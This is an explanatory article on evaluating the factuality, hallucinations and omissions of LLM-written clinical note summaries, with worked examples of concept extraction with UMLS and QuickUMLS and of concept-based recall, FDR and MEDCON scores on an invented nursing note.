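# Factuality and Hallucination Metrics for Clinical Note Summaries

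## Clinical notes, their summaries and the errors summaries make

A clinical note is a record that a nurse, doctor or other clinician writes about a patient's condition and care. These notes accumulate, and *Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare* (Croxford, Gao and colleagues, 2025) reports that one in five hospital patients arrives with a record about as long as *Moby Dick*. Clinicians summarise these records for one another, and large language models (LLMs), programs that learn to produce text from very large amounts of it, now draft many of the summaries. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) lists three such tools that American health systems already use: the chart summariser inside the Epic record system, ChatEHR at Stanford and Chart Hero at Penn Medicine.

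A machine-written summary can leave out something the next clinician needs or state something with no basis in the record. Factuality and hallucination metrics are automatic scores used to look for these two failures. Some use a large medical vocabulary, the Unified Medical Language System (UMLS), to count the medical concepts that a note and its summary share. Others are trained models that score the summary from both texts.

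### Three summarisation tasks

The smallest summarisation task is to condense a single note. Gao, Moen and colleagues (2024), in *Query-Guided Self-Supervised Summarization of Nursing Notes*, trained a system on nursing notes from MIMIC-III, a research database of hospital records. Nursing notes can be badly organised and full of non-standard abbreviations, and the researchers had no human-written summaries to train the system on.

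A hospital course is hard to write. When a patient goes home, a doctor writes a discharge summary, and one section of it, the "brief hospital course", explains in a paragraph what happened during the stay and why. *A Meta-Evaluation of Faithfulness Metrics for Long-Form Hospital-Course Summarization* (Adams, Zucker and Elhadad, 2023) uses hospital data in which the average stay produced 41 notes totaling about 18,400 tokens (the word pieces that language models process), while the doctor's paragraph averaged about 207 tokens. The notes repeat one another because clinicians copy and paste. They also disagree, because patients' conditions change and because a note is occasionally wrong, in which case the summary has to correct it.

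To write a visit note, the software drafts a SOAP note from a transcript of the consultation. SOAP is a standard format with sections for the patient's account (subjective), the findings (objective), the assessment and the plan. *Human Evaluation and Correlation with Automatic Metrics in Consultation Note Generation* (Moramarco, Papadopoulos Korfiatis and colleagues, 2022) studied this task with 57 mock consultations of about ten minutes each. Even a perfect transcript is an incomplete source, because some of what a clinician would write down, such as how the patient looks, never comes up in the conversation.

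In all three tasks, a clinician with the source is the best judge of a summary, but clinicians are slow and expensive. Croxford and colleagues describe work in which clinicians needed about ten minutes to rate one summary, while an LLM filling in the same rating form took 22 seconds and cost about five cents. At those rates, a thousand summaries would take clinicians roughly 167 hours and the LLM about six. Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) recruited 50 doctors to check 450 generated notes for *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*. Gao and colleagues had 3,079 nursing notes in their test set, and their clinician rated summaries of 25. Anyone who wants to compare ten versions of a prompt, or screen every summary before a doctor opens it, will want a score that a computer can produce.

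### An example note

The following nursing note is invented. It is short enough to check by eye and contains most of the features that make automatic scores inaccurate.

> 72F with hip fracture. Denies chest pain, SOB. No fever overnight. Warfarin 2 mg daily, INR 2.6. Pain controlled with Tylenol. Foley removed.

The patient is a 72-year-old woman ("72F"). SOB means shortness of breath. Warfarin is an anticoagulant, a drug that slows blood clotting, and the INR (international normalised ratio) is a blood test that measures its effect. The INR is about 1 without an anticoagulant, and doctors usually aim for 2 to 3 in a patient on warfarin, because clots may form below that range and bleeding may occur above it. Tylenol is an American brand of acetaminophen, called paracetamol in much of the world. A Foley is a catheter that stays in the bladder to drain urine.

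### Faithfulness, factuality, hallucination and omission

A summary is faithful if it agrees with the source note. A statement is factual if it is true in the world, whether or not the note contains it. The two can differ. Patients starting warfarin commonly take 5 mg a day, but the woman in the example takes 2 mg. If a summary gave her dose as 5 mg, checking it against a pharmacology textbook would not reveal the mistake, which is a serious one, but checking it against the note would. *FaithBench* (2024), a collection of test cases for summarisers, gives a non-medical example: if a passage states that water has a smell, a summary that calls water odourless is factual but unfaithful.

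Many papers use "factuality" to mean faithfulness. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) attributes the confusion to different choices about what counts as the fact. Some researchers treat the source text as the fact, which makes the two words synonyms. Others follow *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (2020) and keep "factuality" for agreement with world knowledge. Clinical papers mix the terms too. Gao and colleagues group three scores under factuality and consistency, and each compares the summary with its own note. Readers therefore can't rely on a metric's name and have to find out which text it compares the summary with.

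A hallucination is a statement in the summary that the source note does not support. It may contradict the note or add to it, and it may happen to be true, which *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization* (2021) calls a factual hallucination. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (Williams, Bains and colleagues, 2025) reports similar cases in clinical summaries. GPT-4, a 2023 model, several times added return precautions, which tell patients when to come back to the emergency department, to summaries of visits whose notes contained none. The advice may be sound, but including it is misleading because the next doctor will assume that somebody gave it to the patient.

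A statement in a summary can be supported without repeating the source word for word, but how much inference is acceptable is disputed. *Beyond Literal Summarization* (2026), from the software vendor Augnito, counts a likely peptic ulcer as supported when the patient describes burning stomach pain and antacid use, and counts a family history of diabetes as hallucinated when the patient has denied any family history. An LLM judge told to accept only explicit statements found a mean hallucination rate of 35.2% in 100 visit notes, compared with 10.4% for human annotators and 9.1% for a judge that allowed reasonable inference. Augnito benefits from a lower rate, and the similar averages do not prove that the more lenient judge and the humans objected to the same statements. Still, the gap between the strict judge and the humans is large enough that anyone quoting a hallucination rate should state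 how much inference the checker allowed.

An omission is clinically important information in the source note that the summary leaves out. Every summary leaves things out, so the difficulty is mainly in deciding what is important. *CARE* (2026), a system for flagging errors in medical summaries, counts a source sentence as an omission only if it is both important and not covered by the summary. Clinicians differ about importance. The five general practitioners in the study by Moramarco and colleagues agreed only moderately on the number of incorrect statements in a note (0.541, where 1 is perfect agreement) and less on the number of omissions (0.374), partly because some document thoroughly and others write down only the essentials.

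### How clinicians sort the errors

Adams and colleagues had six clinicians check machine-written hospital courses for three categories of error. "Not in Notes" covers information that appears nowhere in the source. "Incorrect Details" covers information in the source that the summary gets wrong, such as a dose, a date or a symptom the patient did not have. "Missing Details" applies when the summary mentions something but leaves out a fact about it that the reader needs.

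"Missing Details" is narrower than omission because the label has to attach to text in the summary. In a summary of the example note, it could apply to "on warfarin" with no dose, but not to a catheter that the summary never mentions.

The clinicians also recorded the severity of errors in the last two categories. An error was critical if it could harm the patient's present or future treatment, and otherwise minor. Moramarco and colleagues instead reserved "critical" for errors that would lead to medico-legal liability, and Asgari and colleagues used "major" for any error that could change diagnosis or management if nobody corrected it. Changing a single word can be enough to make an error serious. In the study by Kahl, Frieden and colleagues (2026), *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, one physician noticed that a patient's aortic stenosis,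 a narrowing of a heart valve, was severe in the record of a cardiology visit but moderate in the summary.

Error labels also differ between studies. Williams and colleagues' reviewers called an error a hallucination only if the correct value was absent from the original note, and an inaccuracy if the note contained it. Studies also report rates in different units. Williams and colleagues found hallucinations in 42% of GPT-4's summaries, whereas Asgari and colleagues found them in 1.47% of sentences. Differences like these probably explain much of the 1.47% to 61.6% range of published hallucination rates quoted in *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for medical summarisation studies.

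The studies of recent LLMs agree that omissions outnumber hallucinations. In free-text comments on 147 summaries from a tool built into the health record, Kahl and colleagues counted 46 complaints of missing information and 5 of hallucinated or erroneous information. Asgari and colleagues, most of whom work for a company that makes this kind of software, report an omission rate of 3.45% and a hallucination rate of 1.47%. These rates understate the gap because the study divided omissions by the number of sentences in the transcripts and hallucinations by the much smaller number of sentences in the notes. Its counts come to about 3.8 omissions and 0.4 hallucinations per note. A larger share of the hallucinations were major (44%, against 17% of the omissions), but there were still more major omissions (286) than major hallucinations (84).

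### Four summaries of the example note

| Summary | Text |
|---|---|
| A | Hip fracture; anticoagulated with INR in the therapeutic range; pain controlled. |
| B | Hip fracture with chest pain, SOB and fever. Warfarin 20 mg daily, INR 2.6. Tylenol for pain. Foley in place. |
| C | 72F with hip fracture. Denies chest pain, SOB. No fever overnight. Warfarin 2 mg daily, INR 2.6. Pain controlled with Tylenol. Foley removed. |
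| D | Hip fracture. No chest pain or shortness of breath. Warfarin 2 mg daily, INR 2.6. |

Summary A contains no error. A very literal checker might flag "therapeutic range" because the phrase is not in the note, but any clinician would infer it from an INR of 2.6 on warfarin, which is within the usual target. The summary omits the dose, the absence of chest pain, breathlessness and fever, and the removal of the catheter.

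Summary B has five wrong statements. The patient has no chest pain or shortness of breath, the nurse recorded no fever, the warfarin dose is 2 mg, not 20 mg, and the catheter is out. Only the fracture, the INR and the Tylenol are right. Ten times her usual warfarin dose could cause fatal bleeding. Chest pain and breathlessness after a hip fracture would make a doctor suspect a clot in the lung and order an urgent scan. The catheter error is arguably minor. All five errors are hallucinations in the sense above, because the note supports none of them. Yet chest pain, breathlessness, fever, warfarin and the Foley all appear in the note, so under the scheme of Adams and colleagues B has five "Incorrect Details" and nothing "Not in Notes". Williams and colleagues would have recorded five inaccuracies and no hallucination.

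Summary C copies the note verbatim, so it is completely faithful and omits nothing, but it saves the reader no time. Summary D is accurate and spells out the note's abbreviations. It leaves out the fever check, the pain control and the catheter. Whether these count as omissions depends on the reader. For example, a nurse taking over the ward needs to know about the catheter, but a pharmacist checking the warfarin does not.

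### Source notes and reference summaries as yardsticks

A metric compares the summary with either the source note (source-based scoring) or a reference summary that a clinician has written or approved (reference-based scoring).

Scoring a summary against its source needs no extra human work and can be done as soon as the summary exists. However, the source includes trivial details, so the comparison favours long summaries and copied text. *Towards Clinical Encounter Summarization* (2021) illustrates this with a system that extracts the first three sentences of the source, which makes its summaries faithful by definition, even if they are useless.

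A reference summary adds a clinician's judgement of what matters. Lin and colleagues note that a working hospital has no reference summary, because that is the document the clinician asked the machine to write. Where one exists, it is only one of many acceptable versions. If a clinician had written Summary D as the reference, "pain controlled" in Summary A would count as an unwanted extra, although it comes straight from the note.

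Reference notes also contain errors. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, checked 98 clinician-written notes from two public collections against the transcripts of the same consultations. Every note had at least one material discrepancy, with averages of 10.7 per note in one collection and 7.1 in the other. This is a strict standard, because more than half of the discrepancies in the first collection were missing facts, and a concise note can properly leave facts out. The general practitioners in the earlier study by Moramarco and colleagues applied a more lenient standard and still found, on average, 1.3 incorrect statements and 3.9 omissions in each doctor-written note. Some of those "incorrect" statements were the consulting doctor's own inferences.

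*Towards Clinical Encounter Summarization* gives a summary credit only for content that appears in both the source and the reference. A system therefore gets no credit for repeating a reference's unsupported claims, but the method still needs a reference.

### Precision, recall and correlation with human ratings

Precision is the share of what the summary contains that is also in the yardstick. Recall is the share of what the yardstick contains that is also in the summary. If a summary has K items, the yardstick has N, and M items appear in both, then

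precision = M / K and recall = M / N.

If a clinical note contains 20 facts and its summary states 10, 8 of which are in the note, the summary has a precision of 0.8 and a recall of 0.4. Invented content lowers precision, and omitted content lowers recall. Many papers report F1, which is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). F1 is 0.53 in this example, but that value alone doesn't show whether the summary invents or omits content.

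Researchers usually test a metric by measuring how well its scores correlate with human ratings. They score a set of summaries automatically, have clinicians rate the same summaries or count their errors, and calculate the correlation between the two sets of results. The correlation runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no relation. Pearson's coefficient measures how close the relation is to a straight line, while Spearman's measures how similarly the two sets of results rank the summaries. Both coefficients describe the whole set, so a metric can correlate well with clinicians' ratings and still give a good score to a summary that contains a tenfold overdose.

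A metric's correlation also needs to be compared with that of a simple baseline. Moramarco and colleagues timed clinicians as they corrected generated notes and found that the number of sentences in a note had a Spearman correlation of 0.413 with correction time. One version of ROUGE, a common family of word-overlap scores, did worse, at 0.334, when the reference was the consulting doctor's own note. Its correlation rose to 0.627 when the reference was the corrected machine draft, largely because that draft shares its wording with the generated note.

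## Finding medical concepts in a note

Concept-based scores count the medical concepts that a note and its summary share, rather than the words. A program first converts each text into a list of concept codes. It uses a concept extractor, which is software that finds names from a medical dictionary in the text, and the dictionary gives the code for each concept. Some of the extractor's mistakes affect the score.

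### The UMLS dictionary

The dictionary is the Metathesaurus, the main part of UMLS. The US National Library of Medicine builds it by merging existing vocabularies, such as SNOMED CT for clinical findings, ICD-10 for diagnoses and the library's own RxNorm for drugs. *Multi-domain Clinical Natural Language Processing with MedCAT* (Kraljevic, Searle et al., 2020) used the 2018AB release, which had 3.82 million concepts and 14 million names from 207 vocabularies.

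Each concept has a concept unique identifier (CUI), the letter C followed by seven digits. "Heart failure", "cardiac failure" and "myocardial failure" are names for the same concept, so a summary can use one where the note uses another and still match. A name can also belong to several concepts. Kraljevic and colleagues found at least three CUIs for the word "status".

Every concept also has at least one semantic type, a category such as "Sign or Symptom", "Pharmacologic Substance" or "Medical Device". *MedMentions* (Mohan and Li, 2019) counts 127 types and reports that about 92% of concepts have exactly one. The types fall into 15 broader semantic groups, such as "Disorders", which includes diseases, symptoms and injuries. Users can filter by type or group to ignore the parts of UMLS that have little to do with patients. For example, MEDCON, a score introduced in *ACI-BENCH* (Yim, Fu and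 colleagues, 2023), counts only concepts from some of these groups.

### QuickUMLS step by step

MEDCON uses QuickUMLS, a free extractor that Luca Soldaini and Nazli Goharian published in 2016. To install it, a user needs a UMLS licence and two UMLS files, one with the names and one with the semantic types. The installation script, *install.py* on GitHub, stores each English name with its CUI and types.

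QuickUMLS then splits the note into tokens (words, numbers and punctuation marks) and treats every run of up to five tokens as a candidate term. A candidate can't cross a sentence boundary, start with punctuation, or consist only of numbers or only of stop words such as "of" and "the" (*Medical Concept Normalization in a Low-Resource Setting*, 2024). From "Denies chest pain, SOB", the candidates include "chest", "chest pain", "pain" and "SOB".

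The next step is approximate string matching. QuickUMLS breaks each candidate into trigrams, which are overlapping runs of three characters, so "fever" becomes *fev*, *eve* and *ver*. It then looks for dictionary names with similar trigrams. The default measure is the Jaccard similarity. If A and B are the sets of trigrams in the two strings, then

J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|,

the number of trigrams they share divided by the number of different trigrams in the two together. PyPI's *QuickUMLS* page, the developers' documentation, gives a default threshold of 0.7. The following table applies it to some misspellings and one abbreviation.

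| Text in the note | Dictionary name | Shared trigrams | Different trigrams in total | Jaccard | Match at 0.7? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| diarrrhea | diarrhea | 6 | 7 | 0.86 | Yes |
| shortnes of breath | shortness of breath | 15 | 18 | 0.83 | Yes |
| hypglycemia | hypoglycemia | 7 | 12 | 0.58 | No |
| warfarn | warfarin | 4 | 7 | 0.57 | No |
| SOB | shortness of breath | 0 | 18 | 0 | No |

The first misspelling comes from the sample sentence in the documentation. One wrong letter can change up to three trigrams. That matters little in a long phrase, but "warfarin" has only six, so a drug name with a missing letter can be left out of the note's list of concepts.

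The choice of similarity measure can change the result at the same threshold. QuickUMLS also offers the Dice similarity, which is twice the number of shared trigrams divided by the sum of the two terms' trigram counts. For "warfarn" this is 8/11, or 0.73, so the drug is found. Lowering the threshold also recovers misspellings, but it can let in wrong concepts. "Hypglycemia" has a Jaccard similarity of 0.58 with "hypoglycemia" (low blood sugar) and 0.54 with "hyperglycemia" (high blood sugar), so a threshold of 0.5 would accept two opposite conditions as candidates with nearly equal scores.

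Matches often overlap, as "chest pain" does with "chest" and "pain". QuickUMLS normally keeps the best match and drops the others that use the same words. The user can rank matches by similarity, which is the default, or by length. If a nurse types "hip fracturre" and the dictionary contains "hip", "fracture" and "hip fracture", the full phrase scores 0.75 and "hip" alone scores 1. Ranking by similarity therefore keeps "hip" and misses the fracture, because the leftover "fracturre" scores 0.63 against "fracture", which is too low to count as a match. Ranking by length keeps "hip fracture".

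Finally, QuickUMLS accepts only concepts whose semantic types are on a list, which the user can change. Without a filter, ordinary words count as medical concepts, because the UMLS has entries for terms such as "High", "Levels" and "Associated with", all of the type "Qualitative Concept". That type accounts for 9% of the 352,496 concept mentions that Mohan and Li's annotators marked in research abstracts. Mohan and Li later restricted the collection to 21 semantic types and 18 source vocabularies, which removed 42% of the mentions. A filter can therefore change a concept score considerably when neither text has changed. *Clinical Text Summarization with Syntax-Based Negation and Semantic Concept Identification* (2020) recommends filtering for clinical documents because so many UMLS concepts have types unrelated to clinical work.

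### Other extractors

MetaMap, an older extractor from the National Library of Medicine, parses the text into phrases, generates variants of the words in each phrase and scores the dictionary names that match. It can't handle misspellings, according to Kraljevic and colleagues. *Medical Concept Normalization in a Low-Resource Setting* reports that QuickUMLS did slightly better than MetaMap and another established tool, cTAKES, on 1,254 clinical reports and ran 25 times faster on average.

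scispaCy is a package of language-processing models for scientific and medical text. Its models learn from labelled examples which words are medical terms, so they don't need an exact dictionary entry to notice one. Kraljevic and colleagues describe its ability to link those terms to CUIs as limited.

MedCAT, built by Kraljevic and colleagues, also begins with a dictionary. It first corrects spelling, allowing more changes in longer words and never altering abbreviations. When several concepts share a name, it uses the surrounding words to choose among them. It learns each concept's usual context from a large collection of notes, using names that belong to only one concept, such as "chronic obstructive airway disease". About 95% of UMLS concepts have at least one such name. Wherever one appears, MedCAT represents the nearby words, typically two or nine on each side, as a vector (a list of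 numbers) and updates the concept's average vector. For an ambiguous name, it compares the new context with the stored averages and accepts a concept if the similarity is high enough.

Large language models can replace much of this machinery. In *UMCR*, Lamarche and Zouag (2026) gave Qwen3.8-27B written guidelines on what to extract and had it list the relevant terms in a text. Terms that exactly matched a dictionary name received their codes directly. For the rest, the model searched UMLS with software tools, looked at broader and narrower concepts, and chose a code or gave up within eight steps. A last pass removed pairs of terms and codes that broke the guidelines. A single call to the model took about five seconds, and the researchers estimate 2 to 18 seconds per sentence, depending on the type of text. That is slow for the hospital stays in the study by Adams and colleagues, which averaged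 41 notes each.

### How accurate the extractors are

Kraljevic and colleagues compared MedCAT with earlier tools on two public collections. MedMentions contains 4,392 abstracts of biomedical papers. ShARe/CLEF contains hospital documents, and they used 300 discharge summaries and radiology, electrocardiogram and echocardiogram reports. An answer counted as correct only if the tool marked exactly the right words and gave them the right CUI.

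| Extractor | MedMentions precision | MedMentions recall | MedMentions F1 | ShARe/CLEF precision | ShARe/CLEF recall | ShARe/CLEF F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaMap | 0.31 | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.76 | 0.54 | 0.63 |
| cTAKES | 0.28 | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.57 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| scispaCy | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.71 | 0.46 | 0.56 |
| MedCAT | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.74 |

MedCAT has the highest F1 on both ShARe/CLEF and MedMentions, though its own developers ran the comparison. scispaCy's models were trained on labelled data, while MedCAT used none. The ShARe/CLEF results are more relevant to clinical notes, but that dataset doesn't label drugs or procedures, so MedCAT's F1 of 0.74 there doesn't show how reliably it finds a drug such as warfarin. On MedMentions, which labels both, its F1 for them was between 0.43 and 0.52.

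Training on local records helps a great deal. At King's College Hospital in London, MedCAT's F1 for 14 groups of common conditions and symptoms was 0.64 without training. It rose to 0.95 after MedCAT had processed about 17 million of the hospital's documents and learned from clinicians' corrections. The fully trained version scored 0.90 at a second London hospital before any training there.

The comparison does not include QuickUMLS, but Lamarche and Zouag tested it on 11 collections against their own system, UMCR. They accepted an answer if the marked words overlapped the correct ones and the code was right. QuickUMLS averaged an F1 of 0.27, and UMCR averaged 0.51. On ShARe/CLEF, QuickUMLS had an F1 of 0.63 for finding terms and 0.45 when the code also had to be right. On discharge notes from intensive care, the figures were 0.40 and 0.15. The correct answers in those two collections use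 only SNOMED CT, and the researchers restricted QuickUMLS to match.

*MedJEx* (Kwon, Yao and colleagues, 2022) reports a precision of 21.7% and a recall of 62.2% for QuickUMLS on hospital notes, compared with 45.9% and 32.3% for MedCAT. (An appendix gives 21.1% and 60.7% for QuickUMLS.) These figures are easy to misread because the correct answers were jargon that a reader with a seventh-grade education or less would not know. Annotators left out familiar words such as "pain" and "heart", so an extractor that correctly found "pain" lost precision for it. They also marked terms such as "negative" and "evidence", which a clinical filter might properly exclude. The test did not check CUIs.

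Dividing recall by precision gives the number of terms a tool returned for each correct answer in the collection, which is about 2.9 for QuickUMLS and 0.7 for MedCAT. QuickUMLS, which Kwon and colleagues set to extract every possible concept, returned about four times as many terms from the same sentences. Concept scores calculated with the two tools are therefore not comparable.

### Errors that change a score

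An extraction error does not always affect the comparison between a note and its summary. If the extractor gives "Foley" the wrong code in both texts, the codes still match. Errors are damaging when they depend on wording, because a good summary usually rewords the note.

Abbreviations are the most common example. Kwon and colleagues found that the UMLS extractors often missed "yo" (years old) and "s/p" (status post, meaning after a procedure). Other abbreviations are in the dictionary but have several meanings. "Hr" can mean "hour" or "heart rate", and only the context shows which. Other terms can be ambiguous too. Kraljevic and colleagues estimate that about 40% of the concepts in MedMentions need context to identify them.

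Terms inside other terms cause a different problem. Summary D of the example note mentions chest pain but leaves out the nurse's remark that the patient's pain is controlled. If a user sets QuickUMLS to return overlapping matches, it finds "pain" inside "chest pain". The note also contains "pain", so D gets credit for a concept it omitted.

The same drug can have more than one CUI. RxNorm, which supplies many of the drug names in UMLS, has separate entries for brands and ingredients, so "Tylenol" and "acetaminophen" may have different CUIs. A summary that replaces the brand with the ingredient may then appear to have dropped one drug and invented another. Looking up both names in the UMLS release used for scoring shows whether they share a CUI. Strengths can cause the same problem, because UMLS has a concept for "Metoprolol 50 MG" as well as one for metoprolol, a heart drug. Depending on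 how the extractor resolves the overlap, "metoprolol" in a summary may not match "metoprolol 50 mg" in the note.

More generally, the two texts may differ in detail, so that one is coded as a broad condition and the other as a subtype. Reátegui and Ratté (2018), in *Comparison of MetaMap and cTAKES for entity extraction in clinical notes*, tested both tools on records annotated for obesity and related diseases, first with one UMLS concept per disease and then with several related concepts grouped together. Grouping raised the average F1 to 0.88 for MetaMap and 0.89 for cTAKES. *Salience of Medical Concepts of Inside Clinical Texts and Outside Medical Records* compares heart patients' records from different providers. It scores two concepts by how close they are in the UMLS hierarchy, so a condition and its subtype can still match. Inexact matching reduces false mismatches, but it can hide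 a real error if the summary names the wrong subtype.

### One missed abbreviation, worked through

A perfect extractor would find nine concepts in the example note: hip fracture, chest pain, shortness of breath, fever, warfarin, INR, pain, Tylenol and Foley catheter. It would ignore the word "denies", because plain concept extraction does not record whether a symptom is present. Summary D has five concepts (hip fracture, chest pain, shortness of breath, warfarin and INR), all of which are in the note.

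If the extractor's dictionary does not list "SOB" as a name for shortness of breath, the extractor finds eight concepts in the note. Approximate matching can't help, because the two strings have no trigrams in common. The extractor still finds five concepts in D, because D spells the term out, but now only four of them match concepts found in the note.

| | Concepts in the note | Concepts in D | Shared | Share of the note's concepts found in D | Share of D's concepts missing from the note |
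|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "SOB" recognised | 9 | 5 | 5 | 5/9 = 0.56 | 0/5 = 0 |
| "SOB" missed | 8 | 5 | 4 | 4/8 = 0.50 | 1/5 = 0.20 |
| "SOB" given the wrong code | 9 | 5 | 4 | 4/9 = 0.44 | 1/5 = 0.20 |

One in five of Summary D's concepts now looks invented, although the summary has not changed. It would get the same 0.20 if it replaced "shortness of breath" with "nausea", which appears nowhere in the note. Summaries B and C repeat "SOB", which the extractor misses in both the note and the summary, so only Summary D, which spells out the abbreviation, is penalized.

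A user can prevent this error by replacing "SOB" with "shortness of breath" in both texts before extraction. The same approach is risky for "hr", because a simple rule would replace it with "heart rate" even where it means "hour". Users can check for such errors by listing the concepts that the extractor found in a few summaries but not in their notes, then reading the notes to see how many are really absent.

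### Settings to fix and record

Two people can run the same extractor on the same texts and get different concepts if they set it up differently. The table lists the main setup choices for QuickUMLS, which have to be the same for the note and the summary, and for all the systems being compared.

| Setting | Default | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| UMLS release and source vocabularies | None; the user installs them | Determines which names and CUIs exist |
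| Lower-case conversion of names | Off | Usually finds more terms, but may add wrong ones |
| Similarity measure | Jaccard | Dice finds "warfarn" at 0.7; Jaccard does not |
| Similarity threshold | 0.7 | A lower value recovers misspellings and admits more wrong names |
| Window | 5 tokens | Limits the length of the terms it can find |
| Preference among overlapping matches | Highest similarity | Ranking by length favours "hip fracture" over "hip" |
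| Accepted semantic types | A list supplied with the program | Removes general words, and sometimes useful concepts |

A user also has to decide whether to expand abbreviations first, and whether to keep one CUI or all of them when a name has several. Keeping them all lets a single word such as "status" count three times.

When the extractor is based on a language model, the model's version, full instructions and temperature also belong in the record. Temperature controls how much randomness the model uses when it chooses words. Lamarche and Zouag ran their extractor at 0.7, so the same note can yield different concepts on a second run. Repeating the extraction on a sample of notes shows how much of the difference between two summaries' scores could be due to chance.

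## Calculating concept recall and false discovery rate

Once an extractor has turned a note and its summary into two lists of CUIs, all the scores in this section come from three counts: the concepts in the summary, the concepts in the comparison text, and the concepts they share.

### Scores against the source note

Let N be the set of concepts in the source note and S the set in the summary. Gao and colleagues used two scores for their nursing-note summaries:

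UMLS-Recall = |N ∩ S| / |N|

UMLS-FDR = |S \ N| / |S|

N ∩ S is the set of concepts in both texts, S \ N is the set found only in the summary, and vertical bars denote the number of members in a set. Researchers use UMLS-Recall to look for omissions and UMLS-FDR to look for hallucinations. In statistics, the false discovery rate is the share of positive findings that are wrong. UMLS-FDR is one minus precision, so an FDR of 24% means a precision of 76%.

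With a perfect extractor and no filtering by semantic type, the example note has nine concepts. Summary A has four: hip fracture, anticoagulation, INR and pain. The note mentions warfarin but not anticoagulation, so only three of A's concepts match. Its recall is 3/9, or 33%, and its FDR is 1/4, or 25%.

| Summary | Concepts in the summary | Shared with the note | UMLS-Recall | UMLS-FDR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
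| A (accurate, brief) | 4 | 3 | 33% | 25% |
| B (five wrong statements) | 9 | 9 | 100% | 0% |
| C (verbatim copy) | 9 | 9 | 100% | 0% |
| D (accurate, abbreviations spelled out) | 5 | 5 | 56% | 0% |
| D, if the extractor misses "SOB" in the note | 5 | 4 | 50% | 20% |

Summary B, which lists ten times the patient's warfarin dose, gets the same perfect scores as the verbatim copy. Summary A, which contains no errors, has the lowest recall and the highest FDR in the table.

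Recall and FDR can also be combined to compare the number of concepts in the two texts:

|S| / |N| = UMLS-Recall / (1 − UMLS-FDR)

For Summary A, this is 0.33/0.75 = 0.44, or four concepts against nine. The formula is useful when a paper reports only the two percentages.

Neither percentage shows which types of concept were lost or added. Liu, Soni and Nguyen (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of the Quality of Synthetic Clinical Notes Rephrased by LLMs*, sorted the mismatches by semantic type after three small language models had rewritten notes from the MIMIC databases. The rewritten notes tended to lose medical devices, the type that would include the Foley catheter, and to gain concepts from types such as "Natural Phenomenon or Process" and "Clinical Attribute". The researchers took this as a sign that the models add general terms. A general term that is absent from the original note raises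 FDR as much as an invented diagnosis does, so the breakdown is worth checking before calling a high FDR a hallucination problem.

### Scores against a reference summary

If a clinician has written a reference summary, its concept set R can replace N:

precision = |S ∩ R| / |S|

recall = |S ∩ R| / |R|

UMLS-F1 = 2 |S ∩ R| / (|S| + |R|)

The last line is the usual F1 formula, simplified. Suppose a clinician had written Summary D as the reference. Summary A shares two concepts with it, hip fracture and INR, so A has a precision of 2/4, a recall of 2/5 and an F1 of 4/9, or 0.44. Summaries B and C each contain all five of D's concepts and four others. Both have a precision of 5/9, a recall of 5/5 and an F1 of 10/14, or 0.71, so they tie again and score higher than A.

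MEDCON is a version of UMLS-F1 that Yim and colleagues designed for visit notes written from transcripts. It keeps seven of the 15 semantic groups: Anatomy, Chemicals & Drugs, Device, Disorders, Genes & Molecular Sequences, Phenomena, and Physiology. The other groups are listed in medkit, a software library for medical text. Most of them, such as geographic areas, occupations and organisations, matter little in a summary, but Procedures matters a lot because it includes operations, scans and many laboratory tests. If the reference records a hip replacement and the generated note leaves it out, the omission does not lower MEDCON.

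UMLS can classify laboratory tests in more than one way, which affects whether MEDCON counts them. The type "Laboratory Procedure" belongs to the Procedures group, which MEDCON drops, while "Laboratory or Test Result" belongs to Phenomena, which it keeps. INR therefore counts only if the CUI the extractor assigns has a type in one of the seven groups MEDCON keeps. This is worth checking in the installed UMLS files before scoring notes about anticoagulants.

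The filter can change the score of a text as short as Summary A considerably. Without a filter, A's F1 was 0.44. The filter probably removes "anticoagulated", because anticoagulation therapy is a procedure. If INR stays, A has three concepts, shares two with the reference and has an F1 of 0.50. If the filter also removes INR, A has two concepts, shares one with the reference, which now has four, and has an F1 of 0.33.

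The default filter in medkit keeps procedures but drops genes and phenomena, so using it would give a different score from MEDCON's on the same pair of texts.

Yim and colleagues could apply BERTScore and BLEURT, two common scores that rely on trained language models, to sections of a note but not to a whole one, because both can process only a limited amount of text. Counting concepts works at any length, which gave them a practical reason to use a concept score. On their first test set of 40 visits, GPT-4 had the highest MEDCON, at 57.8 out of 100. A smaller model they had trained on their own notes had the highest ROUGE scores, probably because it had learned the notes' headings and stock phrases, but its MEDCON was 48.2.

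A MEDCON score is hard to interpret without a low baseline, which this study provides. For each new visit, a simple program found the most similar transcript in the training data and returned its note. These notes scored 33.3 even though they described other patients. LED, a model built for long documents, scored between 27.4 and 32.7 on the notes it wrote for the actual patients.

### Faithfulness or agreement with a clinician

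A summary can do well against its source note and badly against a clinician's version, because clinicians leave out many things that are true.

*Towards objectively evaluating the quality of generated medical summaries* (2021) shows how much precision and accuracy can differ. Three evaluators counted facts by hand in machine-written text. Precision was the share of those facts that also appeared in a reference description, and accuracy was the share that were correct. A model called Pegasus-CNN had an average precision of 0.32 and an average accuracy of 0.97. Treating precision as a measure of hallucination would imply that 68% of the facts were invented, but the evaluators judged about 3% to be wrong. Another model, Bart-Med, had a precision of 0.59 and an accuracy of 1.0.

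Despite this, some researchers describe overlap with a reference as factual accuracy. In *JMLR*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2024) call UMLS-F1 a factuality metric and say its precision measures factual correctness. In *MultiViewDx*, Wang, Yao and colleagues report "UMLS-F1 factuality" for explanations of diagnoses. The two papers share three authors, Junda Wang, Zonghai Yao and Hong Yu.

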